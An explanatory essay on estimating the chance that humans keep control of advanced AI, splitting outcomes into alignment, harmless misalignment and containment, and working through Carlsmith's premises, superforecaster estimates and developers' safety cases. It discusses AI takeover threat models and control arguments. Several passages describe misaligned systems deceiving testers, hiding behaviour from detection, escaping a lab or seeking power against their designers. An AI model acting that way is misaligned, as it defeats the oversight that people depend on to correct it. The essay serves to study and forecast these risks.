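# Estimating the probability that humans keep control of advanced AI by splitting it into separate branches

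## What human control means and how a probability tree divides it

Computer scientists have worried about machines escaping human direction since the early decades of their field, when Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility. More recently, researchers and philosophers have tried to estimate the probability that humans will still be in charge of the world once developers have built artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best people at work such as science, strategy and persuasion. Nothing like this has happened before, so they can't calculate a frequency from past cases. Many of them break the question into smaller ones, estimate a probability for each, and combine the results.

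The result is a probability tree. Each fork is a question, each branch is a possible answer, and each path from the trunk to a tip is one way the future could go. Humans might stay in charge because developers solve alignment in time, so that the powerful systems they deploy have goals that give them no reason to seize power. If developers fail, monitoring, restrictions or a well-timed shutdown might still stop the systems that try. Systems with the wrong goals might also never become a threat, because they lack the ability or the incentive to take over. The best-known tree is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which combines six successive premises into a single estimate. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* describes a newer, interactive tree on a website where readers enter their own probability for each threat pathway and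 see how sensitive their total is to each assumption.

### What counts as losing control

Human control is the outcome in which humans keep the decisive say over the world's future. Humans lose control if AI systems permanently take that say from them without their consent.

That is a strict definition, and published ones vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, comes close to it, describing a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader, covering the risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" an AI model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) sets the European wording beside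 that of an earlier edition of the international report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A company that cannot shut down one of its models for an afternoon has arguably lost control in the European sense, but it still has a clear path to regaining it.

Control comes in degrees. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), one AI policy practitioner said that "loss of control" covers a "very wide spectrum" of events and, read literally, includes a chatbot getting around one of its own guardrails. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, assigns events warning levels from 0 to 5. A taxonomy in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* has three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. But a forecaster can only assign a probability to an event that either happens or does not, so they must choose one threshold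 and keep to it. Lowering the threshold raises the probability of loss even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI stay the same.

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's work, under *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, pointed out that a forecaster can lower the estimate for misaligned AI by defining that risk narrowly and counting the rest as general AI risk. The reader suggested also asking for an estimate of overall AI risk.

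In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic complaint that people discuss losing control at length without first establishing what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Influence over things is only part of getting what one wants. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook. They treat control as always relative to somebody and to some level, so a person or a firm can lose it while humanity as a whole does not. Under their definition, enough disruption could also make humans lose control without any AI gaining it.

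The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that they lose influence over them. The three-branch tree covers only active loss. Someone who thinks passive loss is more likely can accept every probability in the tree and still expect humans to end up with little influence.

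The definition of human control also has to cover deliberate handovers. Carlsmith's later essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a loss of control as an outcome in which "rogue" AIs, seeking power in ways that neither users nor designers intended, become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. Voluntary transfers of power do not count, so if a future legislature deliberately hands the administration of a country to AI systems, and the systems behave, Carlsmith groups that outcome with continued human rule. It is odd to call this human control, but the two probabilities must sum to 100%, so the outcome has to belong to one of them, and humans did choose it. The handover can still affect the estimate, because systems that already run the courts and the army have much less left to seize if they later go rogue.

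### Misalignment and containment

A misaligned AI system is one whose goals or dispositions lead it to act against what its developers and users intend. Bad results caused by incompetence don't count as misalignment. In Carlsmith's example, a system that trades shares loses money because it misjudged a price. If it was trying to make money, its behaviour was unintended but not misaligned. Misaligned behaviour tends to look competent, and Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

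Not every misaligned system is dangerous on a large scale. Carlsmith imagines an AI running an electrical grid that should supply two towns, but its faulty objectives lead it to supply only one during certain storms. People in the second town may suffer badly, but the system poses no threat to human control because it does not hack into other computers to plan its deliveries better or resist the engineers who come to take it off the grid. Misaligned power-seeking, meaning active efforts, unintended by the designers, to gain or keep power, would pose such a threat. Whether sufficiently capable misaligned systems would nearly always seek power is disputed, and the answer largely determines how often such systems could be misaligned without threatening human control.

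Containment means restraining a misaligned system by monitoring it, restricting what it can reach, correcting it, or shutting it down. Engineers usually call this work "AI control", which is unfortunate because "control" then means both the measures and their intended outcome. Even extensive containment does not guarantee that humans keep control, and they can keep it without any containment if the systems are aligned.

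### Control, survival and a good future

Estimates of human control often appear next to estimates of "P(doom)", a loose name for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The two can differ a great deal. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction from three other bad outcomes. In near-extinction, the population falls drastically for thousands of years. In a loss of autonomy, AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. In a mere loss of control, AI systems hold political power over humanity but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The paper counts all of these outcomes except mere loss of control as failures to survive.

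Cappelen and colleagues classify a world in which AIs run the government and people otherwise flourish as a survival story under alignment, because the AIs do not aim to destroy anyone. In a tree about human control, the same world belongs under loss if the AIs took over uninvited. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also notes that even if humans can never regain control, the result could be a lasting dystopia or the complete marginalisation of humanity rather than extinction. A survival probability from one source and a control probability from another therefore measure different outcomes, and the survival probability should normally be higher.

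Human control does not guarantee a good future either. *Stages of Survival*, by the blogger thezvi, has separate outcomes for a catastrophe that humans cause while still in control and for an AI takeover that turns out not to be catastrophic. A dictator's use of obedient AI to make a tyranny permanent is an example of the first, and would count as human control in the three-branch tree. Carlsmith allows for the second, because his argument treats the claim that disempowering humanity would be a catastrophe as a separate final premise. He also does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power. thezvi thinks disagreements over how to classify such scenarios account for more of the disagreement about P(doom) than people realise.

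### Conditional probability and the three branches

The arithmetic rests on conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The notation P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A. The chance that both occur follows from the multiplication rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

If there is a 50% chance of rain, and a 40% chance that a match goes ahead when it rains, then the chance of a match in the rain is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. The 40% applies only when it rains. With more steps, we keep multiplying, and each new probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to a row of biased coins that decide humanity's fate. Heads on the first coin means survival, tails means tossing the second, and so on. For each coin, we need to know the chance that it lands tails if it is tossed.

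The branches at a fork must also be mutually exclusive, so that no future falls under two of them, and exhaustive, so that every future falls under one. The probabilities at the tips of the tree add up to 100% only if both conditions hold.

The three-branch split below combines parts of several works, and no single forecaster presents it in exactly this form. Alignment and containment correspond to two of the four survival stories in Cappelen and colleagues, and Carlsmith's power grid shows why misalignment without a threat deserves its own branch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three factors that must all be present for a loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. These factors roughly match the three branches, each of which removes at least one of them.

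Suppose first that developers do build powerful AI. Three numbers then describe the tree:

- a is the probability that alignment is solved in time.
- h is the probability that the systems are non-threatening, given that they are misaligned.
- c is the probability that humans contain them, given that they are both misaligned and threatening.

Humans keep control if alignment succeeds, or if it fails and the systems are harmless, or if it fails, the systems are dangerous and containment works:

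P(control) = a + (1 − a)[h + (1 − h)c]

They lose control only if all three routes fail:

P(loss) = (1 − a)(1 − h)(1 − c)

Take a = 0.5, h = 0.3 and c = 0.5. These are round numbers for illustration and nobody's forecast.

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment solved in time | 0.5 | 50% |
| Non-threatening misalignment | 0.5 × 0.3 | 15% |
| Containment | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 17.5% |
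| Loss of control | 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 17.5% |

The first three rows add up to a headline estimate of 82.5% that humans keep control, and the last row is the remaining 17.5%, in which they lose it. Containment works half the time when humans need it, but they need it in only 35% of futures, so it adds 17.5 points to the estimate.

Adding ten percentage points to a, c or h can reduce the probability of loss by different amounts. Raising either a or c from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts it from 17.5% to 14%, while raising h from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts it only to 15%. The probability of loss is the product of the three chances of failure, so reducing one of them lowers it by the same proportion. A ten-point reduction removes a fifth of a 50% chance of failure but only a seventh of a 70% chance.

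The tree has an earlier fork, at which developers either build such AI or never do. They might never build it because the science proves too hard or because governments ban the research. Carlsmith calls never building superintelligent agents "avoiding" the alignment problem, as distinct from solving it. If the chance that developers build powerful AI is 80%, the probability of humans losing control over all futures is 0.8 × 17.5%, or 14%, and the probability of human control rises to 86%. The same forecaster could accurately report either 17.5% or 14%, depending on whether the question assumes that the AI exists.

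The estimate also depends on the period it covers. Carlsmith's premises concern what happens by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues have a few thousand years in mind. Containment that would very probably hold for a few decades may be unlikely to hold for millennia, because small risks accumulate.

### Keeping the branches apart

Making the branches mutually exclusive is harder than it looks. Cappelen and colleagues point out that humanity's survival does not require AI systems with good moral values, because indifference would be enough. A system that cares only about obscure mathematics, or one that leaves for outer space, would not be in conflict with humanity, and they count such cases as alignment. But a company that tried to build a diligent AI office worker and got a system that left for space would not have got what it intended. The definition of misalignment above would put that system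 in the non-threatening branch instead.

A forecaster can count indifferent systems as either aligned or non-threatening, as long as the choice is consistent. If 10 of the 15 points in the non-threatening branch come from indifferent systems, moving them to alignment raises a from 0.5 to 0.6. It also lowers h from 0.3 to 0.125, because harmless misalignment now accounts for only 5 of the 40 points in which alignment fails. With c still at 0.5, the total stays at 82.5%. Raising a but leaving h at 0.3 would wrongly give 86%, with the extra 3.5 points coming from counting the indifferent systems twice.

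Gaps between the branches produce the opposite error, an overestimate of P(loss). Cappelen and colleagues mention several outcomes that don't fit neatly into any branch, including a run of incredible luck in which every takeover attempt fails and a permanent standoff between rival misaligned AIs. They suggest that a fuller model could add a branch for other survival stories. In the three-branch formula, P(loss) is the probability left over after the three routes to control, so any route the forecaster forgets is counted as loss.

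### Why overlapping routes do not add

This example leaves out the non-threatening branch and has two safeguards. Alignment has a 50% chance of success. Containment has a 60% chance of being good enough to hold any system that tried to take over. The two are independent, so containment's chance is 60% whether or not alignment succeeds. Adding the two chances gives a 110% chance that humans keep control, which is impossible. Laying out the four combinations of success and failure shows the error.

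| | Containment good enough | Containment not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment succeeds** | 30% | 20% |
| **Alignment fails** | 30% | 20% |

Humans lose control only in the bottom right cell, so the probability that they keep it is 80%. The sum of 110% counted the top left cell twice, once for each safeguard. In the futures that cell covers, the containment measures would have held, but the systems never tested them.

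Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this in a footnote. Two companies each send a boat to a castaway on a desert island, and the castaway boards the first company's boat. Whether the second company also saved the castaway depends on how we define "save", but for working out the odds of rescue, it is more useful to ask how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first does not. They treat their layers of safety the same way, estimating how likely each one is to work if the earlier ones have failed.

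A tree has to put one safeguard first, though, and the order determines how much of the probability is credited to each. A forecaster who starts with alignment credits it with the whole top row, 50 points, and leaves 30 for containment. Starting with containment gives it the whole left column, 60 points, and leaves 20 for alignment. The total is 80% both times, and the 30 points in the top left cell go to whichever safeguard comes first. The size of a branch therefore doesn't measure how much that safeguard matters. Containment's branch is smaller than alignment's in the first ordering and three times as large in the second, even though the forecaster's beliefs about AI are the same in both.

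The 80% figure assumes that the two safeguards succeed or fail independently. If they tend to succeed in the same futures, the probability that both succeed rises and the total falls. The total can be as low as 60%, which happens when containment is good enough in every future where alignment succeeds. If each safeguard tends to succeed where the other fails, the total can reach 100%.

### The same division in developers' safety arguments

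AI companies face a smaller version of the question whenever they release a model. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) address it with the safety case, a tool borrowed from other industries. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. They sort the possible arguments into four categories, and the first three will look familiar.

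An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with a great deal of computing power. A control argument is that the system might be able to cause one, but not with safeguards in place. For example, a model that could develop a weapon of mass destruction with unrestricted internet access may be unable to do so under monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that even if the system could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards, it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. The fourth category, deference, is to ask credible AI advisers whether other AI systems are safe. Deference has no counterpart in the tree because it is a way to find out which branch one is on and adds no further route to safety.

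Inability, control and trustworthiness correspond roughly to non-threatening misalignment, containment and alignment, respectively. The match is imperfect because a misaligned system may also be harmless if it lacks a motive. The closest match is between control arguments and the number c. As Clymer and colleagues describe them, control arguments assume that some of the models are pursuing their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. A team of testers then looks for such strategies and tries to show that they fail against the safeguards. Like c, these arguments address whether the safeguards hold given that a system is trying to cause a catastrophe. But a safety case has a far narrower scope. It covers one developer's systems over a limited period of deployment, while c has to cover every developer whose systems become dangerous, for as long as the forecast runs.

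In practice, developers combine all three arguments. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal 2026 review by miclchen, gives examples. The evaluation group METR relied mainly on inability when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours, and Anthropic relied heavily on monitoring and other safeguards in its report on the model's potential for sabotage.

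Clymer and colleagues expected that shift, predicting that developers would rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness as systems grew more powerful. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that the first two kinds of argument both require the system's capabilities to lie below some threshold, which sufficiently advanced systems will cross. Control arguments, for instance, become hard to defend once a system is about as good as the human experts who test it, because the testers can no longer be confident that they have found the best attack. In the tree, c and the part of h that comes from inability should therefore fall as capabilities rise, so the total increasingly depends on a. A forecaster who enters one value for h and one for c is averaging over systems of very different strength.

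## Carlsmith's six premises and the branches they contain

The best-known tree averages in this way. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith gives one probability for each of six premises, and each probability has to cover every relevant AI system that anyone might build before 2070. Carlsmith, who then worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described his numbers as unstable and subjective, but he gave them because vaguer phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder for people to see where they disagree.

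Carlsmith's premises concern APS systems, short for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, like scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it models the world accurately enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the program that beat leading human players at Go, plans ahead but isn't strategically aware, because it models only the board.

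Carlsmith's argument is that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. APS systems that never seek power against their designers' intentions once in use will be much harder to build than ones that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in this way on a large scale, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
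5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be (95%).

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the multiplication rule applies:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The headline estimate is therefore about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070.

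### The reasons behind the numbers

To estimate feasibility, Carlsmith relied on forecasts by colleagues and outside experts. One came from a model by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, that starts from the human brain and extrapolates trends in machine learning. It gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative" AI by 2070. Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under 10% seemed "weirdly confident" to him.

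Carlsmith expects strong incentives mainly because planning is useful. Running a company or a scientific experiment means choosing actions by their likely results, and a system that can't do that will be of limited help. He also uses "incentive" broadly. If people want tables and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay just as much for fireproof ones. Similarly, developers could end up with strategically aware planners because training them is the cheapest way to get the work done. He assigns the remaining 20% mostly to the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised tools do the work instead.

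The alignment premise is the hardest to state. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if it would not seek power against its designers' intentions in any physically possible situation, and practically aligned if it doesn't do so in the situations it actually meets. He expects full alignment to be very difficult. Practical alignment could be much easier, because developers can also limit what a system can do and where they use it.

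The premise also compares the difficulty of building safe systems with that of building unsafe ones that companies would still want to deploy. A household robot that kills the cat would not be profitable, so the systems to worry about are those that do well in testing and go wrong later. Carlsmith was unsure how much easier these would be to build than safe ones. A system might deceive its testers, but only if it had something to gain from deployment, and the testers would be looking out for deception. Companies might also misjudge how well they can predict a very profitable system, or release it knowing the risk because a rival is about to do the same. He gave the premise a probability of 40%.

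Carlsmith thought large-scale failures would be likely if dangerous systems were both easier to build and tempting to use. Many organisations around the world would be able to deploy them, some would be less careful than others, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. He still left a 35% chance that failures would not cause a trillion dollars of damage. That is about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and the companies involved would have strong reasons to avoid a disaster of that size. Smaller failures would probably have come first and alerted people, and the systems might have limited abilities or plan only over short periods.

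Damage equal to six hurricanes would still leave humans far from losing all power. After such a disaster, governments might ban whole classes of AI system, and Carlsmith points out that people have held back from technologies before, including human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power. But a world that failed to prevent that much damage may not be able to prevent more. He gives a 40% chance that the power-seeking scales up to full disempowerment. He gives the final premise 95%, the estimate he had thought about least.

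### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith describes the result as a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe by 2070 without all six premises being true. A misaligned system might get out of a laboratory before anyone decides to deploy it. Researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He left out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power.

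He also tried low and high values for the premises, and the total ran from about 1% to about 40%. Modest changes to each premise are enough to cover that range. Six premises at 61% each multiply to about 5%, while six at 46% give about 1% and six at 86% give about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Some critics argue that the six-step form biases the total downwards, a problem known as the multiple-stage fallacy, and he included shorter versions of the argument as a partial check.

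In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Shorter timelines alone can't explain the increase, because the product would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or given more weight to catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

Carlsmith's most recent figure is vaguer. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's entire future in "double-digit" percentages. He sets no deadline and gives no breakdown, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 5%. But he writes that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that working through the most promising plan in detail made him more pessimistic. If he revisited his six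 premises, he would probably raise the 40% for alignment difficulty.

### The three branches inside the argument

Premises 3 to 5 form a three-branch tree. Humans lose control if alignment is too difficult, the misaligned systems seek power on a large scale, and nobody stops them before they disempower humanity. Subtracting each of Carlsmith's probabilities from 1 gives the chance that the corresponding route to human control works: a = 0.6 for alignment, h = 0.35 for non-threatening misalignment and c = 0.6 for containment.

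| Outcome | Calculation | Given premises 1 and 2 | All futures to 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems infeasible, or no strong incentive to build them | 1 − 0.65 × 0.8 | – | 48% |
| Alignment solved in time | 0.6 | 60% | 31.2% |
| No high-impact power-seeking | 0.4 × 0.35 | 14% | 7.3% |
| Stopped before full disempowerment | 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.6 | 15.6% | 8.1% |
| Loss of control | 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 | 10.4% | 5.4% |

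Over all futures, the chance of losing control is 5.4%. This is slightly higher than the headline estimate because the tree leaves out whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Humans keep control in the other 94.6%. About half of that comes from the top row, in which nobody can build APS systems or there is no strong incentive to build them.

The premises don't fit the branches exactly. Premise 3 is about how difficult aligned systems are to build compared with misaligned ones that are attractive to deploy. Even if aligned systems are not much harder to build, a careless company could release a misaligned one, so treating the whole 60% as "alignment solved in time" overstates the probability of that branch.

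Practical alignment causes a bigger problem, because it brings containment measures into the alignment branch. To explain how practical alignment can depend on circumstances, Carlsmith imagines hiring a contractor called Bob, who only cares about money. Bob does the job because he gets paid, he has no access to the company's bank account, and the law discourages him from stealing. An AI system in Bob's position would count as practically aligned for as long as these arrangements held, but containment measures such as restricted access and the threat of getting caught would be keeping it safe, rather than its goals.

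If, for illustration, 15 of the 60 percentage points for alignment come from systems like Bob, moving those points to containment lowers a to 0.45. Misalignment now covers 55% of futures instead of 40%, so h falls to about 0.25, and c rises to about 0.75 because the extra successes count as containment. The chance of losing control is still 10.4%.

The 14% for no high-impact power-seeking also combines different outcomes. In some, the systems are harmless because their abilities are limited or they don't plan far ahead. In others, premise 4 fails because people see the warnings and act on them. Those systems may have been capable of becoming a threat, and human intervention kept the damage down, which looks more like containment. Because of the trillion-dollar threshold, the 14% would also include a case in which misaligned systems grabbed power and did $900 billion of damage before engineers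 shut them down.

Some outcomes in the 15.6% would not feel like successes either. Carlsmith briefly considers futures in which humans can't dislodge a misaligned system, perhaps because it has made too many copies of itself, and end up sharing power with it. Humanity has not been fully disempowered in these futures, so premise 5 is false and they count as containment in the tree. He thinks such a world would probably be in dire trouble already, and he questions how long the arrangement would last.

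### Which number matters most

With Carlsmith's original numbers, raising the chance that alignment succeeds (a) from 0.6 to 0.7 cuts the chance of losing control from 10.4% to 7.8%. Raising containment by ten percentage points has the same effect. Raising h by ten points cuts the chance only to 8.8%, because ten points is a smaller share of that route's 65% chance of failing than of the 40% chance for each of the other two.

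Moving Bob and his 15 points changes this ranking. Containment now applies to 41% of futures instead of 26%, so ten more points on c cut the chance of losing control by 4.1 points, while ten more on a cut it by only 1.9. From the first set of numbers, a funder would think alignment and containment research were equally valuable, point for point. The second set makes containment look about twice as valuable, although nobody has changed their mind about how AI systems will behave. The comparison also ignores the difficulty of gaining ten points, which might be much greater for one than the other.

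Some arguments affect two of the inputs at once. The alignment premise and the power-seeking premise both draw on the idea that power is useful for so many goals that agents of all kinds will tend to pursue it. Thorstad (2026) challenges this idea in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He accepts that power is useful but doesn't think this settles what an agent will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He thinks the argument works only if AI systems would be willing to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity in order to gain power, and that the leading arguments don't show they would be.

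Carlsmith considered a similar objection in 2021, that plenty of humans don't seem very interested in power. He answered that for most people, gaining power takes too much effort. Few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He seems right about effort, but picking up the cheque doesn't hurt anybody, whereas Thorstad's bank robbery example involves gaining power by harming others. How much the objection should lower the estimate depends on whether training gives AI systems anything like Thorstad's scruples.

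Thorstad doesn't give probabilities of his own. A reader who found him persuasive enough to halve the probabilities of both premises would calculate the chance of losing control as 0.2 × 0.325 × 0.4, or 2.6%, a quarter of the original figure.

### The first two premises in late 2026

In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. He illustrated strategic awareness with questions such as what would happen if humans tried to turn the system off, which current language models can answer about as well as most people can. AI has also solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

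Whether APS systems already exist depends on how strictly one reads "advanced capabilities". Carlsmith required capabilities that could automate a powerful activity, such as scientific research or engineering, more or less completely. AI does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, but people still direct it. However, Premise 1 only requires that such systems become feasible by 2070. That is more than four decades away, so a probability much below 1 would be hard to defend.

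Premise 2 looks at least as likely to be true. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and agents are a large part of what they hope to sell. Some doubt remains because a design that doesn't meet the definition might be cheaper or better by the time full APS systems become feasible.

If the premises about feasibility and incentives are both certain and the other probabilities stay the same, the headline estimate nearly doubles, from 5.1% to 9.9%. With 95% for each, it is 8.9%. The remaining doubts about these two premises therefore hardly matter any more, and almost all of the disagreement has to be about the later ones.

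But it is odd to change only the first two premises. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty was an average over every date at which APS systems might arrive before 2070, and he remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress on the problem. If the systems arrive around 2030, researchers will have had about ten of those years, and the systems will have another forty in which to cause a catastrophe before 2070. Both differences raise the estimate above 9.9%.

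Experience with today's weaker agents could push it the other way. Carlsmith preferred warnings to come early, while systems are easier to correct and people have time to learn, but he didn't think warnings would be enough. Developers who penalise a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect, and more capable systems will be better at predicting which ones those are. Fewer visible incidents could then mean either that alignment has improved or that systems have become better at hiding their behaviour, and those two explanations move a in opposite directions.

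### What the superforecasters thought in 2023

Good Judgment, a forecasting organisation, asked a group of its superforecasters to review the argument and estimate the probabilities of the same premises. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, though mostly over much shorter periods. They first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and gave their final answers in May 2023. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) compared their median estimates with his own from 2021.

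The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. They gave 80% for feasibility (Carlsmith gave 65%), 90% for incentives (80%) and 58% for alignment difficulty (40%). They were far more optimistic about the last three, giving 25% for high-impact power-seeking (65%), 5% for full disempowerment (40%) and 40% for disempowerment being an existential catastrophe (95%).

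These answers imply a tree with a = 0.42, h = 0.75 and c = 0.95. If APS systems are feasible and the incentives are strong, there is a 42% chance that alignment is solved, a 43.5% chance of misalignment without high-impact power-seeking, and a 13.8% chance that humans stop the systems in time. That leaves a 0.7% chance of loss of control, about a fourteenth of Carlsmith's 10.4%. Although their estimate of loss of control is lower, the superforecasters thought alignment was less likely to succeed than Carlsmith did.

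The superforecasters and Carlsmith roughly agree on the chance of a major disaster but disagree about what would follow. Multiplying their probabilities for the first four premises gives the chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI does at least $1 trillion of damage by 2070, which is about 10% for the superforecasters and 13.5% for Carlsmith. The superforecasters thought humanity would have a 95% chance of recovering from such a disaster without losing control, while Carlsmith put that chance at 60%.

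Their estimate of the chance of losing control therefore depends heavily on the 95% they give for containment. If they gave 90%, the chance would double. If they gave Carlsmith's 60% and kept their other answers, it would be 5.8%, more than half of his estimate.

The superforecasters' answers weren't entirely consistent. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but when asked directly for the probability that all six are true, they said 1%. Some discrepancy is normal, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of each person's product. On a separate question, they gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200 from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. They gave a 40% chance of AGI arriving by then, which implies a 2.4% risk by 2200.

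The 40% for AGI is also hard to reconcile with their 80% for feasible APS systems by the same date. Carlsmith notes that AGI and APS systems are defined differently, but he isn't sure the difference justifies such a large gap. Definitions mattered to one forecaster, who gave separate answers for two readings of "strategic awareness".

Carlsmith didn't move far towards the forecasters' numbers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how much to trust their record on questions this far in the future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also saw less reason to defer to them on the final premise, which he considered largely a matter of ethics. But he conceded that if higher numbers from them would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him at least somewhat less worried.

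He also saw a pattern, because superforecasters in a separate tournament on existential risks had given lower estimates than his, even after discussing the arguments. A participant in that tournament commented on his post that there had been barely any arguing, at least in their own group. This makes the tournament weaker evidence that superforecasters stay unconvinced after hearing the case for concern.

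The superforecasters' answers are now more than three years old, but their tree is much less out of date than Carlsmith's because they already thought that APS systems would probably be feasible and that people would want to build them. Setting both of those premises to 1 raises their estimate of the chance that humans lose control by 2070 only from 0.5% to 0.7%. Recent progress in AI would make them much more worried only if it changed their minds about how often misaligned systems seek power on a large scale, or about how reliably humans can stop them.

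## The branch in which alignment is solved in time

The chance that alignment succeeds is 60% under Carlsmith's premises and 42% under the superforecasters' answers. Each figure is the chance that several things all go right. Somebody has to find a method of building AI systems whose goals don't lead them to seek power against human wishes. The method has to work on the most capable systems, including any that outperform the people checking them. It has to be ready before developers deploy those systems, and every developer whose systems could threaten human control has to use it.

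Each requirement assumes the ones before it, because there is no point asking whether a method is ready if nobody has found one. The multiplication rule therefore applies inside the branch:

a = P(a method exists) × P(it works on the most capable systems | it exists) × P(it is ready in time | it exists and works) × P(every developer that matters uses it | all of the above)

If each of the four requirements has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four is 41%, close to the superforecasters' figure. To reach Carlsmith's 60%, the four would have to average about 88%. Alignment is only one of three ways for humans to keep control, any of which would be enough, but it works only if all four requirements are met.

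The last requirement can involve further steps. Suppose five developers have dangerous systems, and each has a 95% chance of using the method properly. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five do so is only 77%. In practice they copy one another's techniques and hire one another's staff, which makes them more likely to succeed or fail together and raises the chance that all five succeed. The chance of proper use also depends on the method. One that makes products better will spread without any help, but a company in a race may skip one that delays its next model by six months.

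### Four routes to alignment

Ordinary training might produce aligned systems without much special effort. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the researcher John Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance, reasoning that a powerful enough system might pick up human values while learning from raw data. He thought this was at least arguably more likely to work than many of the more elaborate proposals of the time.

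Failing that, people might find an alignment method through deliberate research. Some researchers build "model organisms", AI models they have deliberately misaligned, much as biologists breed fruit flies with a particular defect. Because the researchers know what is wrong with the model, they can check whether a proposed method finds and fixes the problem.

AI systems might also do most of the alignment research themselves. A common version of this plan uses each generation of models to help supervise and align the next. People must be able to trust the first generation with this work, so the plan can't start until ordinary training or human research has succeeded in aligning weaker systems.

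A slowdown would give researchers more time, making it more likely that an alignment method is ready before developers need it, but researchers would still have to find the method. If governments impose the slowdown, the same rules could require every developer to use the method. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he said that companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that people accept from nuclear reactors.

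Most of these routes can succeed together. If ordinary training is enough, alignment research is unnecessary but does no harm. Human and AI research are already hard to tell apart, because AI does a growing share of the work at the leading companies. A slowdown helps both kinds, unless a ban stops progress before AI systems are good enough to do alignment research, which would leave all the work to people.

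Because the routes overlap, a forecaster has to take them in order, as with the safeguards in the first section. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ordinary training has a 30% chance of meeting all four requirements, human research has a 20% chance if training fails, and AI research has a 25% chance if both fail.

a = 1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75) = 58%

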